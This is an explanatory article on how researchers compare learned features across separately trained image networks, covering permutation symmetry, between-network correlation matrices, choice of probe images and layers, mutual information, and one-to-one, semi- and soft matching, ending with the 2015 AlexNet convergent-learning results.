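# Comparing learned features across independently trained image networks

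## What can be compared between two separately trained image networks

An image network is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and outputs an answer, such as a score for each of 1,000 object categories. Its weights, often millions of adjustable numbers, determine what it computes. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the network gives the right answer for most of a large collection of training images. Training the same network twice on the same images, from different random weights, usually produces two networks that are about equally accurate, but they may not have learned the same features. A feature is a property of images that the network encodes internally, such as an edge at a certain angle, a patch of fur or an eye.

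The term "convergent learning" comes from *Convergent Learning* by Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), who used it to mean that separately trained networks arrive at similar features. They compared four copies of the image classifier AlexNet whose accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. They allowed for two forms of convergence. A single feature may have a near-copy in the other network, or a group of features in one network may jointly represent the same information as a group in the other, even though no individual feature in the group has a near-copy.

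Interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside trained networks. If they explain how one network recognises dog faces, the explanation applies to other networks only if those networks have the feature too. Neuroscientists who use image networks as models of the visual brain face the same problem, and Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, warn them against drawing conclusions from a single trained network. There is now a good deal of evidence for similarity between networks. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, review cases of it across random starts, architectures and training tasks, but they add that nobody fully knows how far it extends and that it depends on the measure used.

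The questions to answer are how to measure which features two networks share, why the strong ones tend to recur, and whether better networks share more features, as the claim that capable models converge implies.

### From pixels to a table of activations

The Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a small convolutional network, the type that dominated image tasks from about 2012 to 2020. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a block of 3,072 numbers, three per pixel. A filter is a smaller block of weights, in this case 5 by 5 pixels by three colours. At each position where the filter fits over the image, the network multiplies each of the 75 weights by the number underneath, adds up the products, and adds one further adjustable number, the bias. This gives one number per position, so each filter produces a grid of 28 by 28 numbers, and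 six filters produce six grids.

An activation function is then applied to each number separately. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The next layer runs its own filters over the six grids instead of the three colours, and later layers filter the output of the layer before them in the same way. The last layers are often fully connected, meaning each neuron takes a weighted sum of everything in the previous layer. After training, first-layer filters often respond to oriented edges and opposing colours, while deeper ones tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

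A *unit* is one channel of a convolutional layer (one filter and the grid it produces) or one neuron of a fully connected layer. An *activation* is the number a unit produces for an image, or for one position in that image. In the 2015 AlexNet copies, the first layer has 96 units, each with 55 by 55 activations per image, and the first fully connected layer has 4,096 units, each with one activation per image.

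A layer's *representation* is a table of its responses to a fixed set of pictures, the *probe images*, with a row for each image and a column for each unit. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) made one for the second-to-last layer of each of 162 networks, using the same 22,248 photographs. About a third of the networks were transformers, the architecture that has largely displaced convolutional networks since 2021. Their representations can be recorded the same way because a transformer's layers also produce a list of numbers for each image.

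Two such tables have the same rows because both networks were given the same images. Their columns don't correspond to each other, and the number of columns may differ. Nearly every method for comparing networks uses the shared rows to compare the columns.

A single column may also be the wrong thing to examine, because a network can encode a property in a combination of units, such as half of unit 3 plus twice unit 11. A weighted sum of this kind, treated as one variable, is a *direction*. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all others are 0. Interpretability research often assumes that features correspond to directions, and Simon and colleagues list this among the field's core assumptions that still need a formal basis.

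### Why unit 7 need not match unit 7

For example, a layer of three ReLU units might receive two inputs, 3 and 1, and feed one output, with all biases set to zero.

| Position | Incoming weights | Activation | Outgoing weight | Contribution to output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, −1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 1 | −3 | −3 |

The output is 4 + 4 − 3 = 5. Now move the third unit to the front, and let each unit take its incoming and outgoing weights along. The activations become 1, 2, 4 and the outgoing weights −3, 2, 1. The output is −3 + 4 + 4, which is 5 again, and it would agree for any other input as well, because the order in which one adds up contributions makes no difference. (The outgoing weights really do have to move. With the old ones left in place the output would be 2 + 2 − 12 = −8.)

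Reordering the units in a layer doesn't change a network's output if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, credit this observation to a 1990 paper by Hecht-Nielsen and write the reordering as a matrix P that shuffles the units. The layer's weights W and biases b become PW and Pb, and the next layer's weights are multiplied on the right by the transpose of P. The transpose undoes the shuffle, so the next layer computes exactly what it did before. This requires every unit in the layer to apply the same activation function to its own input, a condition that Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) state explicitly in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* and that ordinary layers meet. The channels of a convolutional layer can be reordered in the same way, but the positions inside a filter can't, because shuffling them changes what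 the network computes, as *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) notes.

A layer of n units has n! orderings, which is six for three units and roughly a 1 with 150 zeros for AlexNet's 96 first-layer units. For ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers, Ainsworth and colleagues put the total at a 1 with 55,109 zeros. All these orderings are equally good solutions, and which one training reaches depends only on the random choices of the run. There is therefore no reason to expect unit 7 in one network to correspond to unit 7 in another.

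Comparing weights entry by entry has the same problem. In the example, the first row of incoming weights was (1, −1) before the shuffle and (0, 1) after it, so the comparison would show a difference between two networks that compute the same thing. When Ainsworth and colleagues averaged the weights of two separately trained networks, the result worked far better if they first searched for a good reordering of one of them. After this reordering, the loss for a pair of ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures, showed no bump along the straight line between the two sets of weights. On the much larger ImageNet collection, some of the bump remained.

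In a ReLU network, units can be rescaled as well as reordered without changing the output. For example, one can double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones. In the table above, unit 1 would then have an activation of 4 and an outgoing weight of 1, and would still contribute 4.

Two networks can produce the same outputs from different representations, so comparing outputs is not enough to compare representations. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer and a large family of weight changes that leave the output untouched. They proved that, apart from reordering columns in the table of activations, these changes can only add, duplicate or rescale columns, or reverse one of these operations. For example, if the three-unit layer gains a fourth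 unit with an outgoing weight of zero, the output stays the same for every input, but the representation gains a column that can encode anything the unit can compute. With enough spare units, two networks that compute the same function can have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity among their inputs.

That result concerns what is possible, which may differ from what training usually produces. Theiss and colleagues also give conditions under which the ambiguity disappears if one chooses the smallest weights that perform the task. Still, two networks can have equal accuracy, or even give identical answers, without sharing features, so one has to look at their activations to find out whether they do.

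### Variance, correlation and principal components

Most comparisons rely on three statistical tools, which four probe images are enough to illustrate. Suppose units p and q respond to these images as follows.

| Probe image | p | q | (p + q)/√2 | (p − q)/√2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 7.07 | −1.41 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 7.07 | 1.41 |
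| **Variance** | 5 | 5 | 8 | 2 |

*Variance* measures how much a unit's activation changes from image to image. Unit p has a mean activation of 3, so its deviations are −3, −1, 1 and 3. The variance is the average of their squares, which is 5. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. A unit with the same activation for every image has a variance of zero, so its activation can't be used to tell the images apart.

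*Correlation* measures whether two units rise and fall on the same images. To calculate it for p and q, we multiply their deviations on each image, average the products, and divide by the product of the two standard deviations. The average is 3 and the product of the standard deviations is 5, so the correlation is 0.6. Correlation ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means either unit is an exact increasing linear function of the other. Units p and q can be in the same network or different ones, as long as their activations are recorded on the same images. Doubling every activation of q would leave the correlation at 0.6. Li and colleagues chose correlation because it is unaffected by the doubling and halving that ReLU permits.

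*Principal components* are directions within one representation. The first is the weighted sum of units with the largest variance, where the squares of the weights must add up to 1 because larger weights would otherwise inflate the variance. Each later component has the largest variance among directions uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. For p and q, the first component is their sum over √2 and the second is their difference over √2. The first has a variance of 8 out of a total of 10, or 80%. It separates images 1 and 2 from images 3 and 4 more cleanly than either unit does alone. In this field, a *strong* feature most often means a direction like this one, which carries much of a representation's variance over the probe images.

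Strength in this sense depends on scale. Doubling p's activations and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, but the first component now puts a weight of about 0.94 on p and 0.33 on q, and its share of the variance rises to 88%. Rescaling preserves the correlation between units but not the ranking of directions by variance, so it is worth checking whether a claim about shared features relies on the correlation or the ranking.

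### How independent are the two networks?

Separately trained networks can differ a little or a lot. The smallest difference is in the *seed*, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. If two networks differ only in seed and share a feature, the feature did not depend on those choices. The architecture, the task or the training images could each still explain it. Disagreement is most informative in this case, because only the random choices can have caused it.

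Networks with similar accuracy can still represent images differently. Mehrer and colleagues trained ten copies of a small convolutional network that differed only in their starting weights. Each classified between 84.4% and 85.9% of the test images correctly. For each copy, they measured the distance between its responses to every pair of 1,000 images, then calculated how much of the variance in these distances two copies shared. In the last layer, it was 44%. Training on entirely separate images of the same categories made about as much difference as changing the starting weights.

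Next, researchers can vary the *architecture* and keep the rest the same. Mahner and colleagues compared 34 convolutional networks, 21 transformers and nine networks of other designs, all trained to classify the same ImageNet-1K photographs into 1,000 categories. A feature that appears in all of these networks cannot be a by-product of stacked sliding filters, which transformers don't use, but it may well be a by-product of training on the same 1,000 categories.

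Testing whether networks share features because they share a *training objective*, the task they are trained to perform, requires varying that objective. One of the sets Mahner and colleagues used has 25 networks with the same architecture and training images, each trained on a different visual task, from removing noise to naming objects. Features common to all 25 would have to come from the images or the architecture. However, *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (Guth and Ménard, 2024) found only a weak correlation between the encodings of networks trained on true labels and those of networks of the same design trained on random labels. Some studies vary both architecture and objective within one set of networks, such as the 35 networks in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025), all trained on ImageNet-1K.

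The last difference to consider is the *training images*. Mahner and colleagues used seven transformers with the same architecture and objective (matching pictures to their captions), each trained on a different collection, most of them gathered from the web. A feature that appears across these networks is not a quirk of one collection. It is harder to say whether it reflects the visual world at large, because web-scale collections may overlap and people mostly photograph things that interest them. Mahner and colleagues also acknowledge that their networks lean towards tasks humans find useful and that their probe images show everyday objects.

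Off-the-shelf networks usually differ in several of these respects at once. If two such networks share a feature, that is strong evidence that the feature does not depend on any of the differences. If they don't, the comparison can't show which difference is responsible. Comparing networks across architectures, objectives or image collections also normally involves a change of seed, so part of any disagreement would occur even if nothing else changed. Guth and Ménard therefore started with two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random initialization, and used the agreement between them as the reference for all other comparisons.

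## Building the correlation matrix between two networks

Comparing every unit of one network with every unit of another needs only two tables of activations, one from each network, over the same probe images. The result is a between-network correlation matrix, with a row for each unit of the first network and a column for each unit of the second. Li and colleagues built such matrices for their AlexNet copies in 2015. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula on vision networks with up to 5 billion weights. The procedure has five steps.

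1. Choose a set of probe images.
2. Choose a layer in each network.
3. Run every probe image through both networks and record the activations of the chosen layers, so that row k of both tables belongs to the same image.
4. Centre and scale each unit, by subtracting its mean from all its activations and dividing the results by its standard deviation.
5. For each pair of units, one from each network, multiply the scaled activations row by row and average the products.

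As a formula, let Aᵢ be the activation of unit i in network A and Bⱼ that of unit j in network B. Let μ be a unit's mean, σ its standard deviation, and E the average over all rows. The between-network correlation is

R(Aᵢ, Bⱼ) = E[(Aᵢ − μ(Aᵢ)) × (Bⱼ − μ(Bⱼ))] / (σ(Aᵢ) × σ(Bⱼ))

and the within-network correlation has two units of the same network in the same places:

R(Aᵢ, Aⱼ) = E[(Aᵢ − μ(Aᵢ)) × (Aⱼ − μ(Aⱼ))] / (σ(Aᵢ) × σ(Aⱼ))

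The within-network matrix is symmetric because entries (1, 2) and (2, 1) both compare A1 with A2, and the order of multiplication makes no difference. Its diagonal entries are all ones because each compares a unit with itself. The between-network matrix has neither property. Entry (1, 2) compares A1 with B2, while entry (2, 1) compares A2 with B1, a different pair of units. Each diagonal entry compares two units matched only by their position in the layer, which is arbitrary.

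The matrix need not be square. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) compares, among others, a 4,096-unit layer of the convolutional network VGG-19 with a 2,048-unit layer of ResNet50, which gives a matrix with about 8.4 million entries.

### A three-by-three example

Suppose network A has units A1 to A3, network B has units B1 to B3, and the procedure gives this matrix.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
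| **A1** | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| **A2** | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| **A3** | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

A1 has a clear counterpart in B1. Their correlation is 0.95, and no other entry in the first row or column is above 0.30.

The other four units are harder to match. A2 correlates at 0.80 with B2 and almost as strongly, at 0.75, with B3. A3 also has its highest correlation with B2, at 0.78. The pair A2 and A3 seems to overlap with the pair B2 and B3, perhaps because the two networks divide up the same property of images differently. The matching rules determine whether A2 and A3 can both be paired with B2, but they do not change the matrix.

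The entry for A2 and B2 could come from activations like these. (Five images are far too few for a real comparison, since chance alone can produce large correlations.)

| Probe image | A2 | B2 | A2, scaled | B2, scaled | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | −1.41 | −0.71 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.71 | −1.41 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 40 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 30 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1 |

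A2 has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, and B2 has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 14.1. The products of their standardized values add up to 4, and dividing by the five images gives a correlation of 0.80.

B2's activations are ten times as large as A2's, and the scaling removes that difference. This step is also necessary for real networks. In the second layer of one AlexNet copy, Li and colleagues found that a unit responding to horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8, while similar units in two of the other copies averaged about 27. Within a single layer, the most active units averaged one or two orders of magnitude higher than the least active ones.

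A program can do this calculation without storing the activations if it keeps running sums of each unit's activations, their squares, and the products for each pair of units. For A2 and B2, the average product over the five images is 56 and the product of the two means is 40. The difference of 16, divided by the product of the standard deviations (20), is again 0.80. The matrix itself can still be very large. The largest vision networks in the comparison by Dravid and colleagues have around 600,000 neurons each, so a full matrix for two of them would have about 360 billion entries.

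### Choosing the probe images and the layers

Li and colleagues used the ImageNet validation set, which the networks were not trained on, and *Complete or Sparse* uses the same 50,000 photographs. Held-out images are safer for claims about features in general, because training pushes both networks towards the same labels on the same pictures. Deeper units may then agree on a training picture because both networks memorised its label, even if they would respond differently to a new picture of the same thing. Training images are more plentiful, which helps with units that rarely fire, and they are a reasonable choice for studying only how two networks encode the data they learned from.

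A second reason to keep some images apart is that chance inflates the score when the same images are used both to pick each unit's best partner and to score the pair. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) therefore picks partners on one set of images and computes the reported correlation on another. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, did the same in a one-to-one comparison. They picked partners on four fifths of their 872 scoring images and scored them on the remaining fifth, rotating which fifth was held out.

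If one of the networks generates images, it can supply the probe images. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), a search for units that recur across eight vision networks, records a generator's activations while it produces an image and then runs that image through a second network, so the probe set contains only images the generator can produce.

A correlation matrix between two networks may change with the kind of image used to compute it. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) compared pairs of convolutional networks that differed only in seed, first on ordinary ImageNet pictures and then on 17 altered sets, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures with scrambled frequencies. It measured similarity after rotating one representation to fit the other, rather than unit by unit. Early layers were about as similar on the altered pictures as on the ordinary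 ones. Deeper layers were less similar on the altered pictures, and their similarity tended to be lowest on the sets where the networks were least accurate. So when a study reports that two networks share deep features, it matters a good deal whether the probe images resemble the training images.

The simplest way to choose layers is to compare each layer with the one in the same position in the other network, as Li and colleagues did. This works when both networks have the same architecture. Different architectures may not have matching layers, and *Rosetta Neurons* compares units from all layers because the layer where a concept appears can differ between networks. Kapoor and colleagues compared every layer with every other across four convolutional architectures and found that layers correspond roughly in order of depth, so comparing only layers at similar depths probably misses little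 for convolutional networks. Searching all layers makes the matrix much larger and gives each unit more chances of a high correlation by luck.

### One number per image, or one per position

For a fully connected layer, the table has one row per image. For a convolutional layer, there are several ways to turn each unit's grid into rows.

Li and colleagues treated every position in every image as a separate row. AlexNet's first layer has a 55 by 55 grid, so each image contributes 3,025 rows, and 50,000 images contribute about 151 million. A high correlation then requires two units to respond at the same places in the same images. The rows aren't independent, because neighbouring positions cover nearly the same pixels. The two grids must be the same size, so when they differ, *Rosetta Neurons* enlarges the smaller one by interpolation to match the larger. The correlation formula in that paper,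 as printed, omits the division by the number of rows. This doesn't change the ranking of pairs, but the values aren't limited to the range from −1 to 1.

Kapoor and colleagues kept only the activation at the centre of each grid, which gives one row per image. They considered treating each position of each unit as a separate column, but that would turn the 96 units of AlexNet's first layer into 290,400 columns, and the time needed to find the best mapping between two such tables grows with the cube of the number of columns. This is a good reason not to add columns, but the 2015 method adds rows instead, so its matrix stays at 96 by 96. Keeping only the centre also misses anything at the edge of a picture. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may underestimate similarity if a feature sits at slightly different positions in the two networks, although they cite earlier work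 in which the best shift between convolutional layers was usually close to zero.

Chen and Bonner took the maximum over all positions because they wanted to know which features a network encodes, not where in the image they occur. This makes a large difference if two grids are offset from each other. Suppose two units both detect eyes, and each has a grid with a single row of four positions. On a picture with an eye, the first unit gives 0, 5, 0, 0 and the second gives 0, 0, 5, 0. On a picture without an eye, both give only zeros. Across all eight positions in the two pictures, their correlation is −0.14. Each unit's maximum is 5 on the first picture and 0 on the second, so the correlation of the maxima is 1.

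Taking the maximum over positions discards evidence that two units respond to different parts of an object. If one unit fires at a cat's head and the other at its rear, their maxima can still rise and fall together. Averaging over positions has the same drawback and also gives small objects less weight. *Complete or Sparse* uses the average for ResNet50 because the network's second-to-last layer already computes it. Sampling every position seems the better default for early and middle layers whose grids line up. Pooling loses less in deep layers, where each position already depends on much of the image.

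### Before or after the activation function

The correlation between two units can depend on whether it is computed from their values before or after the activation function. Suppose that on four images a unit in one network has the values −9, −1, 2 and 4 before ReLU, and a unit in the other network has −1, −9, 2 and 4. Their correlation is 0.35. After ReLU, both units have the values 0, 0, 2 and 4, so their correlation is 1.

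Values after the activation function are usually the right ones to correlate, because they are all that the next layer receives. With ReLU, how far a unit was below zero has no effect on later layers. *Rosetta Neurons* also uses these values, for the more practical reason that values after ReLU or GeLU (a smoother relative of ReLU) tend to produce more distinct activation maps.

If a unit's value before ReLU is below zero for every probe image, its activation is always zero. Its standard deviation is then zero too, so the correlation formula divides by zero. Researchers usually leave such units out of the matrix. Reporting the number excluded is useful because the percentage of matched units depends on whether they are counted. Their zero activations don't show that one network has features the other lacks, since these units may well activate on other images.

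The correlation is defined for units that fire very rarely, but it can mislead. If two units each fire on only one image out of 50,000, their correlation is 1 if it is the same image and almost 0 if it isn't. Dropping all rarely active units would be a mistake, though. In the second layer of the AlexNet copies, the least active units seemed to Li and colleagues to respond to rare, specific concepts, so a strict cut-off would remove the very features that might be expected to differ between networks. Using more probe images, or images chosen to contain the rare concept, is a better solution.

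### What a high correlation does not show

Two units with a correlation of 0.95 rise and fall together on the probe images, but they may respond to different properties of those images.

Suppose a unit in network A fires when a cat's ears are visible, and a unit in network B fires when a cat's tail is visible. The probe set has 1,000 photographs, 100 of them of cats. Ears and tail are both visible in 80 of the cat photographs, only the ears in 10, and only the tail in 10. If each unit gives 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise, their correlation is 0.88, higher than all but one entry in the three-by-three example. Nearly all of that correlation comes from the 900 photographs without a cat, where neither unit fires. Among the 100 cat photographs, the correlation is −0.11.

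One can test for this with probe images in which the two properties occur separately. For example, one could crop or edit cat photographs so that a quarter show only ears, a quarter only a tail, a quarter both and a quarter neither. The correlation between an ear detector and a tail detector would then be zero, while two ear detectors would still have a correlation near 1. Recording activations at every position also helps if the layer's units respond to small patches, since ears and tails are rarely in the same place.

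This test requires guessing which properties might be confused, and for most units nobody knows. *If you’ve trained one you’ve trained them all* (2022) proposes image inversion to avoid this. The method starts from a different picture, such as one of a bus, and adjusts the pixels until one network's representation of it is close to that network's representation of a cat photograph. If the network relies only on tails, the adjustments should add whatever it detects as a tail, and there is no reason for ears to appear. The altered bus then goes through the second network. If that network relies on ears, its representation of the bus will not resemble its representation of the cat. Similarity between architectures was much lower on these altered images than on ordinary photographs, and the paper concludes that features that occur together lead to a significant overestimate of similarity.

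It is less clear how much of that overestimate comes from things like ears and tails. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) repeated the comparison with more measures and datasets. For ordinary networks, the inverted pictures looked almost identical to the starting pictures, so the changes that produced the required response in the first network were barely visible. If a second network does not respond to those changes, the two networks rely on different things, but these may be faint pixel patterns that no person would call a feature. The inverted pictures contained recognisable parts only for networks trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to their input. In one case, the altered picture gained a fish's fins and texture but not the dark background of the original photograph.

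Klabunde and colleagues also found that the choice of probes can change the conclusion. On inverted images from all three datasets tested, networks became more similar as their resistance to such changes increased. On ordinary photographs, this trend was clear only for the full ImageNet collection.

### Correlation or mutual information

Correlation measures only linear relations. Suppose a unit in one network has activations of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on five images, and a unit in the other network has activations of 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. Their correlation is zero, although the first unit's activation determines the second's.

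*Mutual information* would detect this relation. It measures how much one learns about one variable from the value of the other, and Li and colleagues define it for two units as

I(Aᵢ; Bⱼ) = Σ p(a, b) × log[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is the share of rows in which unit i has activation a and unit j has activation b, p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each unit separately, and the sum runs over all combinations that occur. If the units are independent, p(a, b) equals p(a) × p(b), so each logarithm is zero and the sum is zero. In the five-image example, with logarithms to base 2, the mutual information is 1.52 bits, which is all the information in the second unit's activation.

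Mutual information is harder to estimate, however. In the table for A2 and B2, every activation occurs only once, so the formula gives 2.32 bits, and shuffling B2's activations at random would not change that. To avoid this, one has to sort activations into bins and use many rows. Li and colleagues used 60,000 randomly sampled activations and bins that each held 5% of a unit's values, with a special bin for values at or near zero, because ReLU puts a large share of values there.

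Mutual information also has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish units that rise together from units that move in opposite directions. *Complete or Sparse* loses the same distinction by taking each unit's largest absolute correlation, whereas *Rosetta Neurons* counts only positive correlations as matches. The sign is worth keeping for ReLU units, because a unit that fires on dark patches encodes something different from one that fires on bright patches. Strong negative correlations are rare among ReLU units, though. If two units each fire with equal strength on 5% of images, but never on the same image, their correlation is only about −0.05.

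When Li and colleagues repeated their matching with mutual information, seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same, and they concluded that correlation was adequate. They show these results only for the best and worst pairs in the first two layers, where plots of one unit's activations against the other's also looked simple. The results are therefore weaker support for using correlation alone in deep layers or between different architectures. Like correlation, mutual information can still match a unit that detects cat tails with one that detects cat ears, because tails and ears are often visible together. It is most likely to help with units whose correlations are low across an entire row of the matrix, because correlation could miss a nonlinear counterpart.

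## Pairing units one by one

Li and colleagues used two rules to pair units from the correlation matrix. *Semi-matching* pairs each unit of network A with the unit of network B that correlates with it most, even if that unit already has a partner. *One-to-one matching* allows each unit only one partner and chooses the assignment with the largest total correlation. On the three-by-three example, the two rules give these pairs.

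| Unit in A | Semi-matching | One-to-one matching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | B1, 0.95 | B1, 0.95 |
| A2 | B2, 0.80 | B3, 0.75 |
| A3 | B2, 0.78 | B2, 0.78 |
| **Mean** | 0.84 | 0.83 |

A2 and A3 both have their highest correlation with B2, so a one-to-one matching has to pair one of them with B3. Doing so lowers the correlation by 0.38 for A3 but only 0.05 for A2, so the best matching pairs A2 with B3 and A3 with B2. Taking the largest entries first would instead pair A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, leaving A3 with B3 at 0.40 and reducing the mean correlation to 0.72.

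*Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment* (2020) points out that semi-matching also depends on which network one starts from. Starting from B pairs B1 with A1 and both B2 and B3 with A2, which gives a mean of 0.83 and leaves A3 without a partner. The same paper warns against using semi-matching to rearrange a network. Rearranging B to fit A would include B2 twice and leave out B3, so the result might no longer compute the same function as B. One-to-one matching keeps every unit, so it is the right choice for averaging or recombining weights. Semi-matching is more direct for finding out whether A's features exist anywhere in B, because a unit's score isn't lowered when another unit has the same best partner.

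A stricter rule keeps a pair only if each unit is the other's best partner. Dravid and colleagues use this rule to filter out unreliable pairs. In the example, it leaves A1 paired with B1 and A2 with B2.

### Solving the assignment problem

Two layers of 96 units have far too many possible one-to-one pairings to try them all, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without an exhaustive search. Several methods for aligning the weights of separately trained networks rely on it, according to *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026).

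The algorithm finds the assignment with the smallest total, so we first subtract each correlation from 1. Every assignment uses exactly one entry from each row, so subtracting the same number from a whole row lowers every total equally and doesn't change which assignment has the smallest. The same holds for columns. In the example, we subtract each row's smallest entry (0.05, 0.20 and 0.22), and then 0.05 from the column for B3.

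| Remaining cost | B1 | B2 | B3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A1** | 0 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| **A2** | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| **A3** | 0.53 | 0 | 0.33 |

No entry is negative, so an assignment made entirely of zeros has the lowest possible total. The only zero for A3 is at B2, which leaves B3 for A2 and B1 for A1. In a larger matrix, the first subtractions often don't produce zeros that allow a complete assignment, so the algorithm keeps adjusting rows and columns until one is possible.

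Li and colleagues name a different method, the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm. In its standard form, that algorithm maximises the number of pairs, regardless of how strongly the paired units correlate. A correlation matrix allows any unit in one network to pair with any unit in the other, so every complete assignment would be a valid solution. Anyone repeating the analysis should use an algorithm for the weighted problem, which maximises the total correlation across pairs.

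### Layers of unequal width

Strict one-to-one matching needs two layers with the same number of units. Semi-matching can leave the spare units of a wider layer unmatched, which *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* counts as an advantage. But a wide layer then looks similar to almost any other layer, because it offers so many candidates. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, illustrate this with two three-unit networks that have nothing in common and a six-unit network that contains a perfect partner for every unit of both. Semi-matching gives each small network a similarity of 1 to the large one, which might suggest that the small networks resemble each other.

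Their alternative, *soft matching*, lets a unit divide itself among several partners. If A has N units and B has M, each unit of A supplies an amount 1/N and each unit of B must receive 1/M. Let P(i, j) be the amount that goes from unit i to unit j. Soft matching chooses these amounts to maximise

Σ P(i, j) × R(Aᵢ, Bⱼ)

where the sum runs over all pairs. In the illustration with six units, each small network now has a similarity of 0.5 to the large one. If both layers have the same width, dividing units brings no gain, and the score equals the mean correlation of the best one-to-one matching.

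Suppose B3 did not exist. Each unit of A would supply 1/3, and B1 and B2 would each receive 1/2. The best plan sends all of A1 to B1 and all of A3 to B2, and splits A2 equally between them. The score is 0.95/3 + 0.30/6 + 0.80/6 + 0.78/3 = 0.76, whereas semi-matching from A would give 0.84. Sending half of A2 to B1 lowers the score because they correlate at only 0.30, but the plan has to do so to give B1 its full share.

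This becomes a serious problem if many units have no counterpart. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, simulated a reference layer of 100 units and two candidates. One candidate had counterparts for all 100 units plus 60 units of pure noise. The other had 100 units, 80 of them counterparts. Soft matching scored the first candidate lower, at 0.339 against 0.415, because it had to match the noise units too. Their *partial* version, which matches only a fraction of the total, scored the first candidate higher, at 0.715 against 0.645. To choose the fraction, they plot the matching cost against the share left out and take the point where the curve bends most sharply. The score depends on this rule of thumb, so a study that uses partial matching should also report the fraction.

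### Reading the reordered matrix and the sorted curve

After one-to-one matching, one can reorder the columns of the matrix so that each unit's partner is on the diagonal.

| | B1 | B3 | B2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A1** | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| **A2** | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| **A3** | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

For large layers, researchers usually show the matrix as an image in which high correlations are white and low ones black. A bright diagonal means most units have a close partner of their own. If an entry off the diagonal is brighter than the diagonal entry in its row, as with the 0.80 for A2 and B2, the unit's best partner was paired with another unit. If a whole row is dark, no single unit in the other network is a close counterpart.

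The other common display is a sorted curve with two points for each unit of A, one for its semi-matching correlation and one for its one-to-one correlation. The units are ordered from the highest semi-matching correlation to the lowest. Because this ordering always makes the curve fall, the useful features are how high it starts, how soon it drops and where it ends. A unit's one-to-one point can never be above its semi-matching point. If the points coincide, the one-to-one matching paired the unit with its best match. A gap means that its best match was paired with another unit, and two low points mean that no unit in the other network correlates strongly with it.

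### What Li and colleagues found in AlexNet

Both displays come from the 2015 study by Li and colleagues. Their four networks had AlexNet's five convolutional and three fully connected layers. The original AlexNet restricted which channels could connect so that it could run on two graphics processors. Li and colleagues removed this restriction so that any grouping of units would have to come from training. The networks' top choice was the correct ImageNet category for 58.65%, 58.73%, 58.79% and 58.84% of the validation images. The matching results below come from one pair, Net1 and Net2.

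In the first layer, which gives a 96 by 96 matrix, the semi-matching correlations range from nearly 1 to about 0.3. The best pairs are nearly perfect copies, judging by the image patches that activate them most. The worst-matched units in Net1 respond to patterns that no single unit in Net2 seems to detect. Semi-matching and one-to-one matching give most units the same partner, especially units with high correlations. Where the partners differ, the one-to-one correlation is often much lower. Using mutual information instead of correlation changed little among the best pairs.

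The deeper layers matched less well.

| Convolutional layer | Units | Units in Net1 with no partner above 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

Width can't explain the decline, because layers 3 and 4 are the widest, so their units had the most candidates and the best chance of a high correlation by luck. Li and colleagues write that matches were highest in layers 1 and 5 and worse in between, but this is hard to reconcile with the table, where the share of unmatched units in layer 5 is twice that in layer 2. Layer 1 does match best and layer 4 worst by both their averages and these shares.

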